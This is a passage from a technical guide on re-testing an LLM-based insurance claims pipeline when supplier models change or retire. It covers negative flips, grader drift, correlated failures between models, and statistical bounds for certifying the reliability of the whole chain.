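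The identifier does not keep a model available after its retirement date or cover a product's system prompt. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT to make the model more conversational but kept the same model name, according to its *Model release notes*. A developer who checks a model in a chat app is therefore testing it with a prompt that the claims assistant does not use.

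In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made models' outputs worse while the model versions stayed the same. At the time, Anthropic's documentation described models with the same date in their name as identical on all platforms and said that they "do not change". Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and that a second affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Both affected API customers. According to InfoQ, the causes included a request-routing error, a wrong setting on some servers and a fault in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for a particular chip. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

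The tests in this section would probably not have caught this fault early. Even in the worst hour, a test of 15 requests would have included only two or three affected ones. If 1% of requests were affected for most of August, a probe set of 200 messages would have produced about two bad answers, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Live traffic gives the developer a much larger sample. At the same rate, an insurer that receives 5,000 messages a day would have had about 50 affected answers each day. A running count of empty, overlong or incomplete queries could have shown the rise, provided the fault produced errors of that kind.

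## Re-testing when a model is replaced or retired

When a supplier announces a replacement instead of changing a model silently, the developer knows what will change and when. Suppose Firm A plans to replace the model that writes the search queries. The developer runs 1,000 past claims through the chain, once with the old model and once with the new one, and counts the drafts that reach the right decision. The count rises from 900 to 920.

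### Negative flips

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right, here 40/900, or 4.4%.

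McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gain of 20. It uses only the 100 claims on which the two models had different results. If the models were equally good, these claims should split about evenly, but they split 60 to 40. The test statistic is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact version of the test gives 0.057, so the evidence of a gain is weak.

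Even a tiny p-value would not be enough to decide whether to switch, because the test gives every claim the same weight. Suppose 10 of the 40 flips are excluded claims that the insurer would now pay, at $8,000 each, and the 60 gains are simple claims that no longer go to an employee, saving $30 each. On these 1,000 claims, switching to the more accurate model would save $1,800 but cost $80,000 in wrongly paid claims.

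### Earlier work on backward compatibility

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses two scores to measure this kind of loss. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps, which is 860/900, or 95.6%, in the example. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, here 40/80, or 50%. A low second score is a problem if people or software have learned to work around the old errors. An employee who knows that the assistant often misses one exclusion will check for it, but half of the new model's errors would be unfamiliar to them.

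The researchers' main example is a chain in which a company uses text-recognition software to read receipts, then checks the names on them against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. In a simulation, they retrained the recogniser on a larger data set with some wrong labels. Its average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Fakes spelled with a zero would then mostly get past the check, although nobody had changed the list. Compatibility can suffer even without new data. When the researchers trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same data with different random seeds, the second version got wrong about 5.5% of the cases the first had got right.

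Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the problem in hosted language models. They had five OpenAI models classify comments as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated each move from an older model to a newer one as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of prompt-update combinations, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these flips, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so many were not borderline cases.

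In one of Ma and colleagues' two data sets, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the data but 90% of the flips. The researchers therefore recommend testing groups of similar cases, because single predictions change too often and an overall average hides too much. For the claims assistant, the groups might be empty homes, storm damage and theft.

### Separating flips from ordinary variation

Some of the 40 flips may only reflect chance differences between runs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used repeated runs to look for regressions beyond chance in moves between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as regressed if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. All nine combinations of three model moves and three benchmarks had both regressions and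 improvements. Where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions still regressed. These are shares of all questions, not only of those the old model got right. They are probably higher than a typical product would see, because the researchers chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent.

Xu and Wu also picked one run per question at random to see what a single-run test would have found. It showed 175 negative flips, of which only 87 were reliable regressions, and missed more than half of the 202 regressions in the full data. A developer who runs each claim once will therefore spend much of the review on unreliable flips and miss many real regressions.

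The measured effect of replacing a model also depends on the scoring rule. On an instruction-following test, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict format rules but by only 0.04 points under looser ones. A person reading the answers would hardly have noticed the change, but a program that needs an exact format would have failed more often. Developers should therefore score each output by the rules of the component that receives it.

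### Predicting which cases will regress

A signal that predicted which cases a new version will get wrong would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal across six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried signals from a single model, such as its confidence in its own answer, and signals that compare the two versions, such as the difference in the probability they assign to the same text. The table covers five of the updates. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much bigger jump in ability, and they analysed it separately.

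| Task | Negative flip rate | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 25–29% | New model's confidence |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 29–47% | New model's confidence |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3–24% | Usually the new model's confidence |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 5–55% | Comparison of versions, in three of five updates |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10–25% | Comparison of versions, most often |
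| Programming (MBPP) | 10–14% | Comparison of versions, most often |

The high rates on the two sets of multiple-choice questions partly reflect luck. The old models got at most 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and a new version won't necessarily repeat their lucky guesses.

On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a case that stayed correct with a probability of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly. In live use nobody knows yet which those are, and the figure fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on all the questions.

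Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three results they report showed a clear gain in accuracy (1.8 points on 164 programming problems), and they had picked the signals after seeing the results. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internal values, which closed suppliers don't provide, and the method needs an old model that still runs. For most developers, running the test cases is the only dependable way to find the flips.

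### When the grader changes

Developers often use another language model to judge whether each of those drafts is right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested what happens when that judging model changes but its prompt stays the same. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade, from 0 to 3, how well passages answered search queries, and compared the results with grades given by people. They used two prompts. UMBRELA asked for the grade directly, and EXAM had the model check each passage against a list of questions.

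Newer versions were not consistently better. With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini's grades matched the human grades exactly 56% of the time on one data set and 60% on the other. Switching to GPT-5 Mini lowered those rates to 36% and 39%. With EXAM, the same update raised agreement.

The researchers report a regression rate of 28.0% for that update with UMBRELA and describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades. This can't be right, because agreement fell by about 21 points from about 58%, which means the new model lost more than a third of those correct grades. The figure is consistent with a share of all grades, which makes the negative flip rate about 48%. On the same reading, the negative flip rate for the small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash is about 5%, compared with the 2.3% reported in the paper.

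A grader is therefore also a supplied component, and the developer has to re-test it when it changes. Suppose the developer replaces the grader in the same month that Firm A replaces its model, and the pass rate falls from 90% to 86%. Either the drafts got worse or the new grader is stricter. To find out, the developer can have the new grader mark the stored drafts from the old chain. The developer should also check the new grader against 200 or so drafts that claims handlers have marked, because two graders can agree with each other and both be wrong.

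This check also gives the grader's error rates, which the developer needs to interpret any score. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), the best grader passed about 90% of the correct answers on a company's own test set, but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If those rates are the same for the old and new models, a true gain of 2 points appears as a gain of about 1.1 points, since 2 × (0.905 − 0.375) = 1.06. Both rates are uncertain because they come from only 55 hand-marked answers. The share of wrong answers that the grader passes could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

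The software that runs the tests can also be shut down. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform and the graders documented for it on 30 November, with existing evaluations read-only from a month earlier. Developers should keep their test cases, marks and grading prompts in their own files.

### What developers do when a model is retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source projects respond when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retires a model. The study used commits, the records developers make of each change to their code, usually with a short message. Kim searched GitHub, a site that hosts code, and found 22,555 relevant commits in 17,703 projects. Kim used the model named in the message to match 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

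Two people then independently checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed closely on most questions. Only 62% of the matches were real moves away from a retired model; many of the others just updated a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted for them. The adjustment raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79–84%). In the unadjusted data, the median migration came 39 days after shutdown.

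Longer notice generally went with fewer late migrations, though not always. The shares below are from before the adjustment.

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrated after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

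In Kim's regression, doubling the notice period was associated with about 60% to 65% lower odds of a late migration. Across the 13 retirements, the correlation was moderate (−0.53) and could be due to chance. The Assistants API also differs from the rest in more than notice, because leaving it means rewriting code, which may encourage people to plan.

In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had failed silently because the code caught the error from the missing model and returned something that looked normal. An app for identifying dog breeds, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Few projects measured the effect of the new model. An evaluation or a regression test was mentioned in 4.5% of the commit messages, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks or evaluates something.

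A project that migrated after the shutdown had not always broken first. The checkers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some projects had probably stopped using the model months earlier. The study also misses every project whose messages don't name the old model, and it covers only public code. An insurer's supplier may be better organised than the average open-source project, although popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones.

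Developers also can't count on long notice. According to Kim, Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises three months for specialised versions and warns that preview models may get only two weeks. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, despite its usual six-month minimum. Microsoft, which hosts models for other companies, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and commits to keeping the old model and its replacement available together for a period.

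The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026 OpenAI directed GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who had promptly tested the first replacement would have to decide whether to test the second.

### Adapting the prompts

*Prompt migration* means rewriting prompts so that they work with a new model. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how Tursio, whose product turns questions into database searches, did this after OpenAI retired GPT-4-32k. The old prompts had passed all of the company's tests on that model, but they passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the old model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time".

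To fix the last 2%, the team expanded some prompts from a few lines to a page, and the first migration took a couple of months. The team then drew up 110 test questions from customers' past searches, at three levels of difficulty. It ran them on the new model, rewrote the prompts that failed, and repeated this until everything passed, then ran the older tests. This routine cut migration time to a couple of weeks, and the new prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1. However, that result is weak evidence of how the prompts would handle new questions, because the team kept rewriting them until they passed.

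Casey and colleagues had a different experience at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, they compared possible replacements using the existing prompt. Two models failed because they couldn't reliably produce the required XML format. A third had the same problem until the team added examples of correct output. The team then tested five rewritten prompts on one finalist, some written by hand and some by automatic tools. None was clearly better than the original. Verint's prompt already gave specific formatting rules, while Tursio's left more for the model to infer, which may explain the difference. A developer should therefore start with the old prompt and change it only to fix a failure found in testing.

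### A re-test procedure

For the change at Firm A, the developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Run the old and new models side by side.** Use the same claims on the same days, and change nothing else in the chain. Five runs per claim with each model makes 10,000 runs. Then run the 80 or so claims with the largest differences another 50 times with each model, and judge them on the new runs alone. The total is 18,000 runs, compared with 100,000 for running every claim 50 times. The saving has a price: a claim whose pass rate drops from 100% to 80% has a 33% chance of passing all five of the first runs.
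2. **Review the flips by severity.** Claims handlers read every confirmed flip and score it on the scale from the hazard analysis. Of the 40 flips, 10 might pay an excluded claim, 5 might refuse a valid one, and 25 might send a simple claim to the employee. The developer could accept the 25 if the employee has time, but should not release the new model until it has dealt with the other 15. If most of the 15 concern empty homes, one fix may be enough.
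3. **Adjust the prompts.** If Firm A lets customers set the prompt, the developer can tell the new model to include any period of absence. Otherwise it has to ask Firm A to do this, or add the absence to the queries with its own software. It then reruns all the claims, because a fix for one group can harm another, and adds 200 claims that nobody looked at while changing the prompt.
4. **Test the downstream parts.** The new queries need live searches at Firm B. The developer checks that the clauses still fit under the 3,000-word cap and that Firm C's filter still blocks what it should. It also checks the request settings. Kim found cases in which a replacement model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, so changing the model's name was not enough to restore the service.
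5. **Release in stages.** At first the new model runs on live messages, but the insurer acts only on the old model's drafts, and the employee looks at cases where the two disagree. The new model then takes over 5% of messages, then 25%, then all of them. If the insurer receives 5,000 messages a day and serious flips affect one in 200, the 5% stage will produce about one a day, so it should last for weeks rather than hours.
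6. **Keep a fallback.** Until the shutdown date, this can be the old model. After that, it has to be another model that has passed the same tests, or the employee. The developer's software should raise an alarm when a model stops answering and never invent a default reply.

Some preparation makes all of this quicker. In Kim's study, 94% of the migrations involved editing source code, because the model's name was written into the program. If the name is in a settings file, switching takes one line. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so a program can check them daily and warn the team. A layer of software that can call several suppliers' models is of limited help. Projects that already had one made smaller changes than those adding one, but they were about as likely as everyone else to migrate late.

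Passing these tests tells the developer whether to switch; whether the switch voids an earlier approval is a separate question.

### When the old model has already gone

A developer who starts after the shutdown can't run the two models side by side, so the best substitute is stored outputs. If the developer recorded Firm A's old queries for the 1,000 claims, along with the clauses and drafts that followed, it can still count flips. With only one recording per claim, it can't tell whether the old model got a case right consistently or by luck. Firm B may also have changed its index since the recording, so the developer should resend the old queries on the same day as the new model's queries and compare the clauses returned for each.

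Without recordings, the developer can measure the new model's accuracy on past claims whose correct decisions are known, but can't identify flips between the old and new models. The insurer's files may partly replace the recordings, since they show which drafts the employee approved. A claims handler can then check whether the new chain reaches the same decision on those claims.

The developer may still be able to use the old model. If its parameters are public, the developer can run a copy. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could be worth the price for a few weeks of testing. In the meantime, the insurer can send every claim with a possible exclusion to an employee and use the new model only for simple claims.

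The developer can avoid most of this by recording a baseline before the model's retirement is announced. Five runs on each of the 1,000 claims, stored with the prompts, settings and grades, would be enough to begin a comparison on the day the model becomes unavailable.

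## Calculating a reliability bound for the whole chain

The developer now has a success rate for each part, but the insurer wants to know how often the whole chain gets a claim right. The usual method is to multiply the rates. If Firm A's model, Firm B's service, the drafting model and Firm C's filter each work correctly on 95% of claims, the estimate for the chain is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5%.

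This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, so a claim that causes one part to fail is no more likely than any other to make the next part fail. In practice, some claims are hard for several parts at once. A confused message about a long policy can lead Firm A's model to write a poor query and the drafting model to misread the clauses, while a claim for a broken window is easy for both.

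The calculation also assumes that the chain succeeds whenever all its parts do, which is true only if their contracts fit together. The insurer paid the excluded claim for the empty home even though every part met its specification, and a figure based on the parts' success rates would not have accounted for that loss. The calculation can also underestimate the chain's reliability, because a chain can tolerate some faults, as the agents in the VERSE study did.

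### The error in the product rule

For two parts, the error is easy to derive. Let X be 1 if Firm B's service succeeds on a claim and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for the drafting model. XY is 1 only when both succeed, so its average is the probability that both succeed. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y. Rearranging this definition gives:

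P(both succeed) = P(service succeeds) × P(model succeeds) + Cov(X, Y)

The product rule leaves out the covariance, which is positive when failures tend to coincide. For the probability that both fail, replace X with 1 − X and Y with 1 − Y. The two changes of sign cancel, so the covariance stays the same:

P(both fail) = P(service fails) × P(model fails) + Cov(X, Y)

Suppose each of two parts fails on 5% of claims, and both fail together on 4%.

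| | Product rule | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, as a chain requires | 90.25% | 94% |
| Both fail, which defeats a backup | 0.25% | 4% |

The error is 3.75 percentage points in both rows, but the consequences differ. For parts in a series, the product rule understates reliability, which is a safe mistake. For a backup or a reviewer, it puts the joint failure rate at one claim in 400, when the true rate is one in 25.

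In a longer chain, the product rule's error is a weighted sum of covariances between each part's success and the joint success of all the parts after it. These covariances can be negative. For example, if Firm B's service failed mainly on long policies and the drafting model mainly on short ones, the product rule would overstate the chain's reliability. The developer therefore needs evidence about which failures coincide before treating the product as a safe estimate.

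### Evidence that models fail together

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption on 18,000 tasks. They recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand in their own code repository, but not in an outside registry. In each task, one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, and the second ran one of three models, with 6,000 tasks for each.

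| Second agent's model | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of tasks on which either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, from the same company | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another company | 36.9% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the failures are unrelated. Unlike the overlap in the third column, it does not fall just because one agent is weaker. Ministral 8B failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowered the overlap and made that model look more independent than Gemma. The odds ratio shows that switching to a different model clearly reduced the dependence, but the difference between the two replacement models could be due to chance. The researchers therefore detected no further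 reduction from choosing another company's model.

With the same model in both roles, the product rule predicts that both agents succeed on 38.1% of tasks and both fail on 14.6%. The actual figures were 59.7% and 36.3%. Both predictions were too low by about 21.6 percentage points, and the two errors match because the formulas make them equal.

Some of this overlap may have arisen because a bad output from the first agent made the second one fail. But in two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's work, reusing the same model also produced more joint failures than using different models.

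The tasks were short jobs in retail and finance, such as adding up orders, applying refund rules and checking transactions against limits and watch lists. Fixed code scored the answers. The main experiment used mid-sized open models that failed on more than a third of tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger models. The researchers tried only one replacement from each company, and the replacements differed in ability as well as training. They also chose the odds ratio after seeing the results, though their original measure led to the same conclusion about sharing a model. Varun Bhardwaj is affiliated with the company that develops the certification software the researchers evaluated.

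A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that a model's developer does matter somewhat. It compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points to this agreement on the first set and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. These figures do not measure how often both models are wrong, so they do not contradict the experiment with agents.

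Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way than the company's name to predict which models fail together. They compressed two models' answers to open-ended questions together to measure how much structure the texts shared. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers in separate tests averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth or so of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. For the claims assistant, the developer should count joint failures on its own past claims instead of relying on company names or text similarity.

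### What a reviewer or a vote adds

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates the fraction of errors a reviewer catches by multiplying the fraction it normally catches by the fraction whose causes it does not share with the model it checks. By this formula, a reviewer that normally catches 90% of errors but shares half of their causes with the drafting model would catch only 45%.

Another weakness of voting is that the rule that combines the votes can fail too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings. Over ten runs per chemical, the best model never failed, the middle one failed in 7 of 87 usable runs, and the weakest failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote failed once in 90 runs. It protected against the weakest model's failures but was not clearly better than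 the best model alone.

If the two weaker models had failed independently, both would have failed in about three runs, but this never happened. This is weak evidence against dependence, because the middle model failed on only one chemical and the weakest on three, and with so few chemicals the failures were likely not to overlap by chance. The vote failed once, when a server error removed one model's answer. The other two then had to agree, but one had omitted a warning.

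Tunctürk and colleagues therefore treat the voting rule as a part with its own failure rate. If it fails on 5% of requests, the system fails on at least 5%, however many models vote. A developer who adds a second drafting model should test the rule for resolving disagreements as carefully as the models, including what it does when a model is unavailable.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

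The developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible reliability of a chain from the parts' success rates alone. Reliability is lowest when no two parts fail on the same claim, because their failure rates then add up. It is highest when the failures overlap as much as possible, which makes the chain as reliable as its least reliable part. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

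| Success rate of each of four parts | Lowest for the chain | Product rule | Highest for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

With four parts at 95%, the product is only 1.5 points above the floor of 80%, so a developer loses little by quoting the floor. With four parts at 75%, the failures could together cover every claim, so the floor is 0% and useless. Adding a backup doesn't raise the floor without further evidence, because two parts that each fail on 5% of claims could fail on the same 5%.

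These figures assume the success rates are exact. If each 95% comes from 190 successes on 200 test claims, the developer can be 95% confident only that all four rates are at least 90.4%, which lowers the floor from 80% to 61.5%. Small test sets can therefore lower the floor much more than dropping the independence assumption does.

If the drafting model's failure rate includes claims on which Firm B's service missed the deciding clause, the calculation counts those failures twice, once against each part. *Raven* (EverMind AI, 2026) proves a version of the floor that avoids this, which is 100% minus the sum of the parts' error rates, with each rate measured only on cases where all the earlier parts succeeded. This version also doesn't require the parts to fail independently. However, a part's average score on a separate benchmark does not give the right rate.

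### Raising the floor by measuring parts together

Suppose a chain has three parts, each of which succeeds on 60% of tasks. Their failure rates add up to 120%, so the floor on the chain's success rate is zero. The developer then tests the parts in pairs and finds that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks.

The retriever succeeds on 60% of tasks. The retriever and the model both succeed on 46.5% of all tasks, and so do the retriever and the filter. These two groups of tasks add up to 93%, but both lie within the retriever's 60%, so all three parts succeed on at least 93% − 60% = 33% of tasks.

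For longer chains, a computer can do the same reasoning by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of constraints allows. A chain of four parts, for example, has 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program treats the probability of each pattern as an unknown and each measured rate as a limit on the sum of some of these probabilities. It then finds the lowest probability that every part succeeds, given all the limits. Each limit is a range that allows for sampling error in the measured rate.

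Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to four copies of Mistral Small that worked separately on the same 717 tasks. All four copies succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The success rates for single copies and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55% on this joint success rate, and adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Without sampling error, the same rates would have put the true figure between 52.7% and 53.4%, so most of the remaining gap between the bound and the observed rate came from the size of the sample.

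The researchers had complete results for all four copies, so they could have calculated a floor of about 50% directly. Linear programming is more useful when a developer can test parts in groups of two or three but not all together, for instance before the chain is complete. The number of unknowns doubles with each added part, so the method suits a chain of four parts but not one of fifty.

### Why fitting a model of dependence can mislead

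Developers can also assume a particular form of dependence and fit it to the measurements. A common model in reliability work assumes that one hidden factor, such as task difficulty, links all the failures. In the three-part example, such a model estimates that all the parts succeed on 39.2% of tasks. But a chain that succeeds on only 33.0% can have exactly the same rates for single parts and pairs, so developers cannot tell from those rates which figure is right.

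Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated the chain with a true rate of 33.0%. For each set of results, they fitted the hidden-factor model and calculated a lower bound that should have been at or below the true rate 95% of the time. The bound was at or below the true rate in 36% of 200 simulations with 250 tasks, and in 1% with 2,000 tasks. More data reduced the margin of error around 39.2%, which moved the bound further above the true rate.

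When the hidden-factor model was correct, the bound held in 94% to 96% of simulations. The linear programming floor held in every simulation in both cases. A developer can still use a fitted model for a rough estimate, but should not certify its lower bound without evidence that the assumed form of dependence is right.

### Running the whole chain

If the developer can run the whole chain, the results already include any dependence between its parts. Suppose it runs 300 randomly chosen past claims and every decision is right. To find a 95% lower bound, it asks which success rate p would produce 300 successes in a row only 5% of the time:

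p³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.990

The developer can be 95% confident that the chain succeeds on at least about 99.0% of such claims. With one wrong decision, the bound would be 98.4%. The new chain from the previous section, which got 920 of 1,000 claims right, would have a bound of about 90.4%. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

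Testing the four parts separately is much less efficient than testing the whole chain. If each part passed 300 tests without a failure, the lower bound on the chain's reliability would be 94.2%, even though the developer had run four times as many tests.

The figure of 99.0% applies only to the versions the developer ran and to claims like those in the sample. If Firm B changed its search, the developer would need another 300 runs to get a new bound of the same kind. If it had tested each component separately, it could keep the results for any component whose behaviour and inputs had not changed. A developer whose suppliers update often may therefore want to use whole-chain runs for the main figure and component tests for a quick, weaker estimate after a change.

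### Stopping when the results look good

These bounds require the developer to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose it wants to show a success rate above 90% but checks the 95% bound after every run and stops as soon as the bound passes 90%. It could stop after 29 successes in a row, after 46 runs with one failure, after 61 with two, or after 76 with three. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the chance of passing at 29 runs is 4.7%, which is within the permitted 5%. But the chance of passing at some point in the first 76 runs is about 10%, and it keeps rising with further runs.

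An anytime-valid test allows the developer to check as often as it likes. One way to build such a test is to keep a running score, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 1.055. After each failure, halve it.
3. Issue the certificate if the score reaches 20.

If the true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.055 + 0.1 × 0.5, or just under 1, so the score does not tend to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the score then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test needs at least 56 successes in a row instead of 29, and each failure adds about 13 more. Other multipliers are valid if their average is no more than 1 at the 90% limit, but a poor choice makes the test slower.

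Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this method on 8,000 simulated series of 500 tasks, using a limit of 80%. With each of six sets of multipliers, at most 4.7% of the series led to a false certificate. The method assumes that if a chain's reliability is at or below the limit, its chance of success on the next run never exceeds the limit, whatever the earlier results. Runs don't have to be independent.

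A high score is evidence only about past runs. The researchers fed their software 340 failures in a row after it had issued a certificate, and the certificate remained in force. Keeping it in force is correct for the original claim, but the certificate would misdescribe the current system. The developer should restart the score after any known change at a supplier and keep looking for unannounced changes.

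A developer who wants an estimate instead of a pass-or-fail result can use a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a series of ranges, one for each number of runs, with a stated probability that every range contains the true value. The developer can stop once the range is narrow enough, which saves money when people have to mark each answer.

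*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead argues for Bayesian estimates, which combine test results with a stated prior belief and do not depend on why the tests stopped. These estimates don't limit how often a developer will issue a false certificate, which may matter to an insurer comparing many products. They also assume that the model behaves consistently throughout the evaluation, so an unannounced change during testing can invalidate them.

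### Adding suppliers' guarantees to the calculation

Engineers who verify cars and drones with learned parts face a similar problem, and they often have guarantees from suppliers. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such guarantees with mathematical proofs and simulated tests. The tool gives each part an assume-guarantee contract, which works like an interface contract. If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool uses p₁ + p₂ − 1 as the lower bound on the probability that both hold, which is the same floor as before. This bound holds even if the parts do not fail independently, but the method assumes that the evidence for each contract comes from independent tests.

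In one of the researchers' examples, an automatic braking system has a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The system uses the middle of the three distance readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the middle reading must be accurate too, even if the camera is wrong. The tool therefore needs no perception tests for the 35% of situations that meet both conditions and can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%.

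After eight hours, the tool showed that the car kept a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. For a drone, the guarantees raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. These results are for simulated vehicles and depend on the suppliers' guarantees being true, which the tool does not check. Vin and colleagues also fix the number of tests in advance to avoid the stopping problem.

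Firm B is unlikely to guarantee that its search always finds the deciding clause, but the developer's software can skip the search when a customer's entire policy is no longer than 2,400 words. It can give the drafting model the full text instead, so that neither Firm A's query nor Firm B's index can cause a missing clause. The developer would still have to test the drafting model on short policies, but would need live searches only for the longer ones.

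## What a developer can certify and when the certificate lapses

Before relying on the claims assistant, the insurer will probably want the developer to sign a claim about it. The developer might sign any of four claims, and they need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Conformance:** the drafting model meets its contract when its inputs meet theirs | Tests on recorded inputs that pass every contract check | The claims handlers marked the tests correctly, and future claims will resemble the recorded ones |
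| **Fault tolerance:** the drafting model copes with a list of input faults | Tests with each fault planted in recorded inputs | Planted faults resemble real ones |
| **Tested performance:** the chain met its target on certain dates | Runs of the whole chain on randomly chosen claims | No supplier changed anything during the test, and the sample was typical |
| **Continued safety:** the chain will stay safe | Nothing sufficient, though monitoring and re-testing help | Suppliers' future changes, future claims, and how people will use the drafts |

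Suppose the drafting model reaches the right decision on 460 of 500 insurance claims with good clauses. The developer can be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 89.7% on such claims, which supports a claim of conformance. But the claim of conformance covers a draft only if the model received the deciding clause, and nobody can check this on a live insurance claim without reading the policy. Firm B promises only that the model will receive that clause 97% of the time. The insurer therefore knows that the claim of conformance covers most drafts, but not which ones.

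The developer can certify tolerance only for faults that the model handles well. If the model makes the same decision on 196 of 200 claims after the developer shuffles the clauses, it meets a 95% standard. It passed only 61% of the earlier tests with a missing clause and 48% of those with contradictory clauses, so the developer should publish those rates as limitations.

A claim of tested performance describes the chain as it was when tested, so it stays true after Firm B rebuilds its index but no longer describes the chain the insurer is using. The developer should also run its tests for silent changes before and after the performance tests, in case a supplier's component changed partway through.

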